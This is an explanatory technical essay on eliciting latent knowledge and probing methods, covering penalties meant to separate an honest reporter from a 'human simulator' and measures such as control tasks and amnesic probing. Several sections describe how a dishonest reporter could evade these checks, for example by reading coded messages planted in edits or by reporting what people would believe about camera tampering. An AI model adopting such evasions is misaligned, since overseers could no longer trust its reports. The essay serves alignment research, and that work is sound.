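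Some approximation methods return a range that is certain to contain the true probability. Others give an estimate that is within a stated error most of the time, say within 0.1 in 95% of cases. Others simply find the closest answer they can within a family of simpler models. However, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) shows that several relaxed versions of the inference problem, which people use in the hope of faster computation, are still hard.

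The ordinary case is probably the relevant one for most scenes in a vault. People can usually tell where an object went by watching a room, without solving anything like a 100-switch puzzle. Puzzles that hard seldom arise by accident, but people design locks and ciphers so that others cannot work backwards from what they see.

The vault's search procedure could also produce hard cases. If the owner rejects every plan that the reporter identifies as a theft, the remaining plans will include harmful ones whose consequences the predictor did not work out. The procedure is likely to find more of these as it tries more plans. An honest reporter could answer that the diamond's fate is unknown, and a cautious owner could reject those plans too, but this would also rule out safe plans whose consequences are just as hard to infer.

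## Training penalties that expect the answer in a particular place

Penalties on a reporter's length or running time don't account for which of the predictor's values the reporter uses. The human simulator needs the values that represent what the footage will show, while the direct translator needs the values the predictor used to predict that footage. Several proposals use this difference by restricting where in the predictor a reporter can read values, or by penalizing it for reading them from the wrong place.

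Many of these penalties depend on the answer being local, meaning that the same small set of the predictor's variables determines it on every input. For example, the answer is local if a single variable represents whether the diamond is present, but not if the answer is a claim in a list whose order changes from input to input.

### Charging for values computed late

Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty based on the order in which the predictor computes its variables. The predicted footage comes last, because no further computation is needed after it. The reporter can choose which of the predictor's values to read, but it is penalized for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. This is similar to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads that branch off early.

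A reporter could easily avoid this charge by reading only the inputs and the predictor's random draws, which come first, and working out the rest itself, including the footage. The penalty therefore has a second term:

penalty = computation behind the values read + the reporter's own computation.

The sample code in ARC's report does this more simply, by giving the reporter only the early footage, the actions and the random numbers the predictor used, and penalizing running time. The reporter must recompute anything else it needs, and late values take the longest because they depend on many earlier ones. This method can work even if the predictor never stored the answer, since the reporter can also use the early values to compute something the predictor skipped.

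Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. An honest reporter can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the end of the footage, because its answer depends on whether people will see a clue.

Suppose predicting one hour takes 10¹⁵ steps, spread evenly over the hour, and the theft happens in the tenth minute. For the honest reporter, the penalty counts ten minutes of prediction, about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ steps, plus the 10¹² steps needed to translate an answer spread across the network. For the simulator, it counts the whole hour of prediction plus the simulator's own 10¹⁰ steps. The simulator's penalty is now about six times the honest reporter's, whereas under a plain penalty on running time it was a hundredth of the honest reporter's.

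In the counterexample, what people will believe is settled before what is true. In the fifth minute, a careful robber rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond. In the thirtieth minute, the robber decides whether to take the diamond, and will take it only if nobody can notice. An honest reporter has to follow the prediction to the thirtieth minute, while a dishonest one can stop at the fifth, when it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe.

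More generally, a fast reporter reads the prediction from the beginning and looks for any argument that lets it stop, perhaps by running a rough simulation of the rest. An honest reporter answers "yes" only after finding an argument that the diamond is in the room. A reporter that also accepts an argument that people will believe the diamond is there can stop sooner. In the robber's case, accepting either argument saves 25 minutes of prediction, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, so even a long search for an argument can save computation overall.

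The faster rule has to give correct answers in training, and it can do so even when someone has rigged the camera. If that person then leaves the diamond alone, "yes" is the right label, and the dishonest reporter reaches it faster. Christiano and colleagues add that this doesn't require a robber, since the vault's own search procedure could choose this kind of tampering because the reporter does not report it.

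### Reading only a few values

Entrants in the 2022 ELK contest suggested other ways to separate the two reporters. Some proposed penalising the number of variables a reporter reads. Others proposed adding a "reconstructor", a model that tries to predict the footage from the values the reporter sees, and penalising the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. The Alignment Research Center sorted these entries by who chooses the values.

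If the reporter chooses which values to read, the proposal fails again in the robber's case. The reporter may need only one value, recording that the camera is rigged, to predict what people will believe, but it needs thousands to find out what happens to the diamond. Adding a reconstructor doesn't solve this, because the values that reveal people's beliefs may still incur the lower penalty.

A designer could instead assign a small, fixed set of values to each question. This would suit a simulation in which the answer always lies in a particular region at a particular time, but it fails if the answer moves. In the earlier network with 1,024 slots and a ten-bit address, a reporter given the address and 100 fixed slots receives the right slot on 9.8% of inputs. It has to guess on the rest, so it is right about 55% of the time overall. It needs 922 slots to be right 95% of the time.

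The human simulator may not have this difficulty, because the predicted footage is always at the predictor's output. If a few parts of the picture show what people will think, a fixed set that includes them allows human simulation but makes honest answers impossible.

The remaining option is to pick the values at random for many different reporters and hope that some receive enough to translate but not enough to simulate. ARC thinks that getting even one direct translator into such a collection would be most of the achievement. Spread answers make this unlikely. Suppose each reporter receives each value with probability q, the true answer is the parity of 100 values, and any one of 20 other values is enough to tell what people will believe. The probability that a reporter gets all 100 values and none of the 20 is

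q¹⁰⁰ × (1 − q)²⁰.

Even at the best choice of q, about 0.83, this is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. If just one value revealed people's beliefs, the best choice of q would give about one suitable reporter in 270, so the proposal might work in some networks. But footage usually shows the same thing in many pixels and frames. Choosing values in correlated groups could improve the odds, though ARC expects the same counterexample to work against cleverer patterns too.

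Another group of entries avoided the need to select individual values by having a second model compress the predictor's whole state into a summary. The summary is good enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. It could preserve honest answers even if they were spread across the state or kept changing location.

However, the compressor can get around this by running the human simulator itself, working out how likely each set of answers would seem to a person, and encoding one of them efficiently. This summary can be shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. ARC doubts that a compressor could always do this with a feasible amount of computation. It expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

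### Editing the predictor's state

In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski looks for a test based on cause and effect. Demski first considers searching the predictor for variables that affect one another as the barrier, the diamond and the camera do in people's model of the vault. This could work if the predictor simulates the vault forwards. But a predictor that works back from the picture to the diamond computes its value for the picture first. If you edited that value and reran the computation, the value for the diamond would change, even though changing a real picture would not move the diamond.

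Demski therefore uses the reporter to make the edit. The contest version has four steps:

1. A person questions the reporter about an episode and picks a different answer to one question, such as "the diamond has gone".
2. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer.
3. It recomputes everything downstream of the change.
4. The reporter, which nobody has told about the edit, answers other questions, and the person judges whether its answers are plausible together.

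The attraction is that the person knows the diamond is gone, even though the footage may not show it. They know this however complicated the plan is, because they specified that outcome.

In the earlier example with two cameras, suppose both show a diamond. If people's model has the same probabilities as before, people would put the chance that the diamond is there at about 71%. Changing only the first camera's picture lowers this to about 12%, so this small edit is enough to make a human simulator answer "gone". Nothing else depends on that picture, so the second camera still shows a diamond every time. The edit that makes a direct translator answer "gone" changes the diamond variable itself. This affects both cameras, and the second then shows a diamond only half the time. A person could notice the difference over many trials.

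The test is much harder to run if the answers aren't local. If an answer is the parity of 100 bits, flipping any one of them reverses it. That gives 100 equally small edits, which may have different side effects because each bit may also help predict something else. Nothing in the test identifies which edit corresponds to removing the diamond. If the answer is stored in different places for different inputs, the procedure also has to find it for each input before changing it.

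Non-local answers also allow a reporter to fake the edit. The reporter monitors one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, it simulates a person as usual. If that part has changed, it treats the change as a coded message describing what the person wants to suppose, and simulates someone who has seen the footage and knows about the supposition. Twenty bits can distinguish more than a million suppositions, so writing the message is likely to be the smallest change that gives the required answer, and the answers that follow will seem consistent.

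*ELK Thought Dump* contains essentially the same counterexample. Demski says this reporter looks suspicious because it always reads its notes from the same place, and asks whether a penalty could use this. But an honest reporter with local answers also reads from fixed places, so such a penalty could count against the reporters for which the test works best.

Adding random noise after the edit might erase the message. A reporter can protect against this by repeating the message, but that makes the edit larger and so less likely to be the smallest one. Adding noise could therefore be enough if removing the diamond changes only a few values. However, if the diamond consists of 100 million cells, removing it properly could mean changing most of them, while a 20-bit message with 1,000 copies of each bit takes at most 20,000 changes. Noise might also alter the honest reporter's answers, since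 they depend on many details of the predictor's state.

Another fix is to use one reporter to make the edit and a second to answer the questions. The second would not be able to interpret the first one's code unless both had learned the same code or the second could infer it.

### Counting gates

Evan Hubinger and colleagues would choose reporters by the size of their Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple operations (gates) such as AND and OR. This method doesn't require knowing where the predictor holds an answer. A Boolean circuit has no loops, so repeating a step takes more gates, and circuit size is therefore similar to running time. Hubinger and colleagues accept the argument that a translator can reuse the predictor's inference, but they also accept its main weakness, which is that the training questions may not require hard inference.

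They add a bonus for reporters that depend heavily on the predictor. This develops a proposal by Christiano and colleagues, who compare a direct translator to a dictionary. If the predictor's variables change their meanings, the translator produces gibberish, but a human simulator keeps working as long as the footage is represented the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters that work with many different predictors.

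A human simulator can avoid that penalty by memorising the expected predictor and answering nonsense for any other. This takes few parameters if the predictor consists of a few physical laws applied to many atoms. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that it is even easier to memorise only the predictor's size and answer nonsense for any smaller one.

Their replacement asks how much the reporter's success tells you about the predictor. Leaving out a term that is the same for all reporters, it is approximately

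score = c(f) − c(M′),

where c counts gates, f is the reporter, and M′ is the smallest predictor with which f would still answer all the training questions correctly. The lowest score wins.

If each step in the earlier running-time example counts as one gate, the predictor has 10¹⁵ gates, the human simulator has 10¹⁰ and the translator of a spread answer has 10¹². Suppose the simulator relies only on the predictor's model of people, which also has 10¹⁰ gates. The simulator's score is then 10¹⁰ − 10¹⁰ = 0. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the translator needs the whole predictor, because it doesn't work out the answers itself. Its score is then 10¹² − 10¹⁵, or about −10¹⁵, which is far lower than the simulator's, so the penalty strongly favors the translator.

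Memorising no longer helps, because each gate of the predictor that a simulator checks adds one gate to M′ but also at least one to the simulator. The simulator would gain only if it could confirm many gates at once, for instance by testing the result of a long calculation. Hubinger and colleagues think such a shortcut is hard to find but can't rule it out. Under their full definition, checking the predictor's size doesn't help the simulator either.

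A more serious difficulty is that the translator may not need the whole predictor. A fake predictor could contain the human simulator, work out what a person would answer, and write that answer into the variables the translator reads. All the answers would be right in training. Hubinger and colleagues assume that writing an answer into these variables takes about as many gates as reading it. The fake predictor then has about 1.02 × 10¹² gates, and the translator's score is −2 × 10¹⁰. The translator still wins, but by a much smaller margin.

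An answer spread across many parts of a network can be much easier to write than to read. A fake predictor can produce any parity by setting one bit and leaving the rest at zero. It can also make a translator that scans the whole vault find a diamond just by putting one at a single position. Faking the diamond takes little more than 2 × 10¹⁰ gates, so the translator's score is about 9.8 × 10¹¹ and the human simulator scores better. The objection is weaker if the reporter has to answer many related questions, because the fake predictor must then produce a whole, consistent scene.

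Hubinger and colleagues don't say how to apply the score in training. Someone would have to find M′, or at least estimate its size, for each candidate reporter.

### Why a penalty has to depend on the predictor

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argues that a training method that ignores what happens inside the predictor cannot find the direct translator in the worst case. The direct translator depends on the predictor, so a method that chooses the same reporter for every predictor must choose the wrong one for some.

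Suppose two predictors each have variables 7 and 8. In the first, variable 7 tracks whether the diamond is there and variable 8 tracks whether the picture will show one. In the second, the roles are reversed. The picture is accurate in every training episode, so the two variables agree throughout training. One reporter reads variable 7 and another reads variable 8, and both have the same length, running time and training answers. A penalty based only on these properties cannot be used to match each reporter to the right predictor.

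In this example, the wrong reporter gives perfect answers in training and reports the picture afterwards, so training does not reject it. One reader objected that a translator attached to the wrong predictor would probably produce nonsense, not a human simulator's answers. That is likely for two arbitrary networks, and training would then reject the reporter.

The argument also applies to the gate-counting score, even though that score was meant to reward dependence on the predictor. M′ is a hypothetical predictor that depends only on the reporter and the training questions, so each reporter keeps the same score with either of the two real predictors.

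The penalty for late values can distinguish the predictors if they compute what happens to the diamond before they compute the picture. Demski's edits can too, because changing the diamond variable affects the picture but changing the picture variable doesn't affect the diamond. Both methods meet Gao's requirement because they use how the predictor computes its values, but meeting it isn't enough to make them reliable.

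If the answer isn't held in one fixed place, fixed sets of values no longer work, and Demski's edits have no clear target. The penalty for using late values can still be applied when answers move or are spread out, because the reporter can recompute what it needs. But this penalty assumes that the truth is settled before people's beliefs are, and that order is reversed in the careful robber example. Compression and gate counting don't require the answer to have a fixed place either, but they have the other weaknesses described above.

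The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead aims to distinguish cases where the predictor's forecast shows a diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it shows the same picture because of tampering. This distinction depends on the reasons for a prediction, so it may be possible to draw it even if no variable records where the diamond is.

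## Whether a probe reads out an answer or computes it

To find out whether a real network has worked out an answer, researchers usually train a probe on its activations and check how often the probe is right. A high score is hard to interpret because the probe learns from examples labeled with the correct answers, so it may have learned to work out the answer itself. For example, a probe with a hidden layer (a layer of units between its input and its output) can learn to compute the parity of two bits that the network never combined, and it will be right as often as if the network had stored the parity. Like any ELK reporter that works out answers itself, such a probe may fail on cases that are too hard for people to label.

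Debate over this question began around 2019, when researchers were using probes to find out what early language models had learned about grammar. In a typical task, a probe had to label a word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech using only the activations for that word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asked whether a probe's success means that the activations encode grammar or that the probe has "just learned the task". Researchers still use the measures that came out of the debate, though the language models from that period are long outdated.

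### Activations hold no more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that this question rests on a false choice. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that the activations R provide about the answer T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's surprise on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average surprise is an upper bound on it. Better probes give tighter bounds, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is.

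A network computes its activations R from its input S, and this processing cannot add information about the answer T. I(T; R) therefore can't exceed I(T; S), a rule called the data-processing inequality. If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, the input can in principle be recovered from the activations, so the two quantities are equal. In that case, a network that has solved a problem holds the same information about the solution as one that has only copied out the question.

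An unrestricted probe with unlimited training data therefore measures how fully the input determines the answer, regardless of what the network computes. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. Signals in the retina may be enough to identify the object in front of a person, but this doesn't mean that the retina recognises objects. In the vault, if the early footage and the actions determine what happens to the diamond, the predictor's first layer contains the answer in this sense before any inference has taken place.

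The argument also leaves out everything the network has learned. The predictor's knowledge of thieves and cameras is in its parameters, which are the same for every input. A probe with unlimited labelled examples could relearn all of it from the labels.

Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from this limit. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, they extracted more information from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so they must hold at least as much information as fastText's numbers. The estimate for BERT was still lower in several languages, because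 the probes had too little data to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define how *easy* an answer is to extract, and left that to others.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed giving each probe a second task that the network cannot have learned. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech in their data, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. The probe has to memorise these tags, and its performance shows how much it can learn without help from the network:

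selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

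The large hidden layer raises the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so the probe's accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, a common way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not.

Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word representations. These accuracies suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so it depended less on recognising individual words on the trained layer.

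Pimentel and colleagues object that this favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with the random-tag control. A probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall its tag, and some activations make that easier than others, so random tags don't isolate what the probe learns by itself.

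A probe can also have high selectivity when it computes the answer itself. Suppose a network stores 20 random bits and never combines them. A probe with 20 hidden units can find their parity by counting the 1s. The first unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output alternately adds and subtracts the units. This probe has 441 adjustable numbers. A suitable control task gives each of the million or so possible patterns of bits its own random label. The probe can't store a million labels in 441 numbers, so it does little better than chance on the control task, and its selectivity is above 40 points. A probe large enough to memorise every label would have a selectivity of zero on the same network.

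Control tasks therefore detect a probe that memorises, but not one that computes the answer by a short general rule. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. The parity example shows that this claim is too strong, because a probe can also have high selectivity when it computes the property itself.

### Description length

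Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the correct labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, n labels with K possible values take n log₂ K bits. A good probe lets her send much less, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the cost of conveying it counts too:

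description length = bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ p(label | activations).

Voita and Titov estimate this in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's parameters, and parameters that need little precision take fewer bits. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in batches and never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, they both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. The total code length is short if the probe learns the task from few examples.

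Code length and accuracy gave very different results on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. A probe on ELMo's representations of single words, before ELMo takes account of the sentence, scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267 kilobits to send and the real ones took 163. On the first ELMo layer that uses the sentence, the random tags took 470 kilobits and the real ones took 85. The variational code also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On the same ELMo layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 55 in the first and 35 in the second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

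In a separate set of experiments, the online code also distinguished trained ELMo from a version with random weights more clearly than accuracy did. A probe for parts of speech was 97.8% accurate on the trained network and 95.7% accurate on the random one, while the online code needed 192 kilobits to encode the labels with the trained network and 294 with the random one.

This scale has no cutoff between reading an answer and computing it. It measures the length of a probe's description, not the amount of computation, so a short probe can score well even if it takes far too long to run. Suppose the available probes are those that compute the parity of some subset of the activations. Specifying the right subset of 20 binary activations takes 20 bits. If the network has already stored the parity in a 21st activation, specifying that activation takes about 4.4 bits. The stored parity therefore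 saves fewer than 16 bits in total, even over a million labels. An ordinary neural probe would need a much longer description to compute parity, so the measured difference depends on which functions are simple for the chosen kind of probe.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues make that choice explicit. They fix a family V of allowed predictors and ask how well the best member can do:

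H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

This quantity is called V-information, or usable information. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V is limited, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message doesn't increase the mutual information between the text and its topic, but it makes the topic predictable for a model that can read only plain text.

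If V is the set of linear probes, the network with 20 uncombined bits has zero usable information about their parity. Each bit is independent of the parity, and a linear probe can do no better than give every case a probability of 50%. Once the network stores the parity in an activation, the usable information is one bit. Mutual information is one bit in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. V-information separates reading from computing here because linear probes can read an activation but can't compute a parity. This separation depends on the choice of V. If V includes probes with 20 hidden units, the usable information is one bit in both cases.

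Xu and colleagues did not design the measure for probing, but two of their experiments bear on it. In one, they generated videos of two digits that move by fixed rules, so any two frames have the same mutual information, however far apart they are. When they restricted V to one kind of image-predicting network, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. In the other, they tested representations trained with other researchers' methods to hide sensitive attributes, such as gender, from one class of networks. Different classes could often still extract the attribute. A failed probe therefore shows only that its family can't extract the answer.

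### What the activations add to the input

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend usable information to ask what activations add to a baseline B, such as the identity of the word. One could train separate probes on the activations and on the baseline and subtract their scores, but this can mislead. A layer that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would do worse than the plain word, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contained just the part that the word leaves open. Conditional probing therefore gives the baseline to both probes:

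conditional score = performance on (B, activations) − performance on (B, zeros).

The conditional score estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, activations). In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first layer that uses context and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline was in information that the word itself already provided. In RoBERTa, a 2019 model with twelve layers that use context, information about parts of speech that the word didn't provide lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction indicated.

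For ELK, the obvious baseline is the predictor's own input. With an unrestricted family, the score is then always zero, because the input determines the activations. With linear probes, the score is zero if the network has only copied the 20 bits and one bit if it has stored their parity. Of the measures so far, this comes closest to showing what the network has computed, although the result still depends on V. A stricter baseline would also include the predicted footage, and so contain everything a human simulator uses. A positive score would then mean that the other activations make the answer easier to extract than it is from the evidence a viewer has.

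Even so, a network can make an answer easier to extract by accident. In a wide layer with random weights, some units will happen to respond to useful combinations of inputs, and a linear probe on top of them behaves like a larger probe with a random hidden layer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on the language model Pythia-6.9B at many stages of its training. When the task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a drink, the probe was already right 92.8% of the time before the model was trained. Researchers therefore need to compare a positive conditional score with the score for an untrained network.

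### Learning from limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, take up the question of ease that the 2020 argument left open. They replace the ideal probe with a learner that starts with certain prior beliefs and has seen only N labelled examples:

I_N(R → T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T | R).

The first term is the learner's average surprise on new cases after N examples without the activations, and the second is the same quantity with them. The priors are chosen so that I₀ is zero. As N grows, I_N approaches the mutual information if the learner considers the true relationship possible, and the V-information of the learner's family if it doesn't. I_N can be negative, because a learner may pick up false patterns from a few examples and predict worse with the activations than without them.

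In the experiments with little data, activations from BERT and similar models made predictions of English grammatical relations worse, while fastText's simpler representations improved them. With more data, the more complex models overtook fastText in English. For parts of speech, even random numbers assigned to each word slowly approached fastText's performance, as the theory predicts, because both representations identify the word.

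A learner built to assume that the answer is the parity of some subset of the 20 bits, with every subset equally likely at the start, can extract on average more than 0.99 of the one available bit after 30 examples. A learner that treats each pattern of bits as unrelated to the others can extract only about 0.00003 bits, because it has seen labels for only 30 of about a million patterns. The network has not computed any part of the answer in either case. The learning curve measures how well the activations suit the learner's built-in assumptions, so it shows how easily that learner can get the answer but not whether the probe reads it out or computes it.

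### The dispute over simple probes

Those who prefer simple probes argue that a weighted sum can do little to compute an answer itself. Ivanova and colleagues describe another reason from neuroscience, where many researchers use linear probes because they think the next brain region could read signals the same way. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from one layer of an artificial network to the next are not linear, so a network may use information that a linear probe can't find.

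A clear case is an answer whose location varies. In the earlier network with 1,024 slots and an address, the best linear probe weights every slot equally and ignores the address. It is right about 51% of the time and extracts about 0.0007 bits, whereas a network that uses the address to find the right slot gets the answer every time.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, looked for the same weakness in real models. They grouped a model's activations so that each group contained only one part of speech and flat boundaries could separate groups with different labels. Four of the five models they tried needed only 17 groups, one for each part of speech, while the largest version of RoBERTa needed 1,487. Yet a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of that model's training examples, so a linear probe may miss little in practice.

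By contrast, a large probe risks computing the answer itself. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules, and tried to remove from their activations any signal about which atoms a molecule contains. Probes made of many decision trees still predicted a quantity that depended only on those atoms. The paper concludes that the probes had reconstructed the missing signal. The result also fits the view that the signal must still have been there in some form, since the probes had nothing else to work from.

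Hewitt and Liang disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about a pattern of errors. ELMo probes with a hidden layer often mislabeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while linear probes did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two clues on its own, that the word was a name and that it ended in "s". If so, the mistake is not evidence about ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues answer that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall, so they are less likely to misrepresent what the activations contain.

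Ivanova and colleagues would choose how much to limit a probe based on the research question. If the question is only whether the answer can be predicted from the activations, the probe needs no limit. If the question is whether later layers could use the answer, the probe should be able to do about as much computation as those layers. An ELK owner could accept a probe that does a lot of computation, as long as it stays right on cases that nobody can label. A researcher who wants to know whether the predictor had already worked out the answer needs a more limited probe and a comparison with the input.

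### A line or a scale

Zhou and Srikumar describe the work of getting from an input to an answer as a distance that the network and the probe cover together. The extremes are a network that has stored the answer in its own variable and one that has only copied the input. Nothing in the network marks where, between these extremes, reading becomes computing. The number of operations doesn't mark it either. Most people would call a weighted sum of 10,000 activations reading, but not a check of whether the diamond is inside the walls, even though the sum takes 10,000 multiplications and the check takes six comparisons.

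A small probe can also supply information the network lacks. In the earlier chain example, a linear probe with two adjustable numbers could learn the missing 0.2 and 0.7 from labelled examples. The probe would be too small to memorise random labels, but the answer would be undetermined without the labelled examples.

The line between reading out an answer and computing it is therefore a convention. Researchers can define "reading" as taking one weighted sum over one layer, which is useful for comparing layers or networks. But the work left for the probe is a matter of degree, and it varies in at least three ways: how long the probe runs, how long its description is and how many labels it needs. A single score would hide these differences. For example, a program that factors numbers needs no labels, whereas a probe would need about a million to learn a dictionary of a million arbitrary codes.

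Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, try to remove the labels. They train the whole language model further by reinforcement learning but reward its answers at random, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. In one experiment, the training prompts consisted of an instruction to solve a maths problem followed by random text. The model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Picking the best run uses correct answers, but choosing one of 32 conveys at most five bits of information about them. The method shows what a model can achieve with further training, but because that training changes the model, it can't show that the original had already worked out the answers.

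### How recent studies control their probes

Most probes in the 2026 studies are still linear, but the controls are now more specific to each question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use. It builds its probe from only 16 pairs of prompts, so the probe has little opportunity to learn the task itself. It then tests the probe on separate data and compares it with a random direction in the activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses more flexible probes that combine activations from every position in a text, because they can recover signals that no single position holds.

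Several studies adapt the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which intermediate states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. Early states help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

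*Excess Separability* (2026) tests whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. It requires a probe to beat both random labels and the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets of questions. It also treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that the information is absent.

*Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that control tasks don't settle whether a probe reads out an answer or computes it, because a strong probe can succeed even on activations without any structure. The paper instead converts activations into a small set of symbols without using labels for the property in question. Someone still has to match the symbols with known answers to learn what they mean, but the symbols are fixed before that step.

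Tests with random labels also fail to detect a probe that relies on the wrong information. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a robot-control network to estimate how much of a task remained. The estimates accounted for 95% of the variation, and in a separate check, even much larger probes did far better on true labels than on shuffled ones. The researchers then kept the camera images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, and the linear probe's estimates hardly changed. It had probably relied on the images alone, which was enough as long as the robot was doing what the instruction asked.

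They retrained a probe on a deeper layer, using examples with swapped instructions that they labelled as no progress. The new probe did respond to the instruction, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary cases, partly because the labels for those cases were rough guesses. In the vault example, a probe that reads whether the picture will show a diamond could pass every random-label control in the same way. Detecting this would require correctly labelled cases in which the picture is misleading.

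## Testing whether the network itself uses what a probe finds

A probe can read an answer correctly from activations that the network does not use. To test whether it does use them, researchers run the network up to some layer, change the activations there so that the probe's answer changes, then run the remaining layers as usual and look at the output. If the network uses what the probe found, the output should change in the way the new answer implies.

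In the vault, editing the activations until the probe reads "the diamond has gone" should change the predicted footage. As with Demski's edits, predicted footage from a second camera would help show whether the edit changed the network's model of the diamond or only its prediction of the first camera's picture.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes a philosophical case for such tests. Yetman holds that an internal state represents something if four conditions are met: the state carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it supports behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. A map of Toronto also meets the first condition, because it carries information about the streets, but it wouldn't meet the second for someone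 who could only use it to soak up spilled milk.

### Removing what the probe found

One kind of causal test removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and then delete every direction in the activations that the probe uses. If W is the probe's matrix of weights and P is the projection that deletes those directions, then

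W P h = 0

for any activations h, so the probe can no longer distinguish the cases. A new probe may find other directions, so they repeat the procedure until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

"Amnesic Probing" tested how well BERT could still identify words from its final layer after information about various grammatical properties was removed from that layer's activations. Before any removal, BERT identified the correct word about 94% of the time. Any damage to the activations might hurt BERT's performance, so the paper also tested removing equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

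| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

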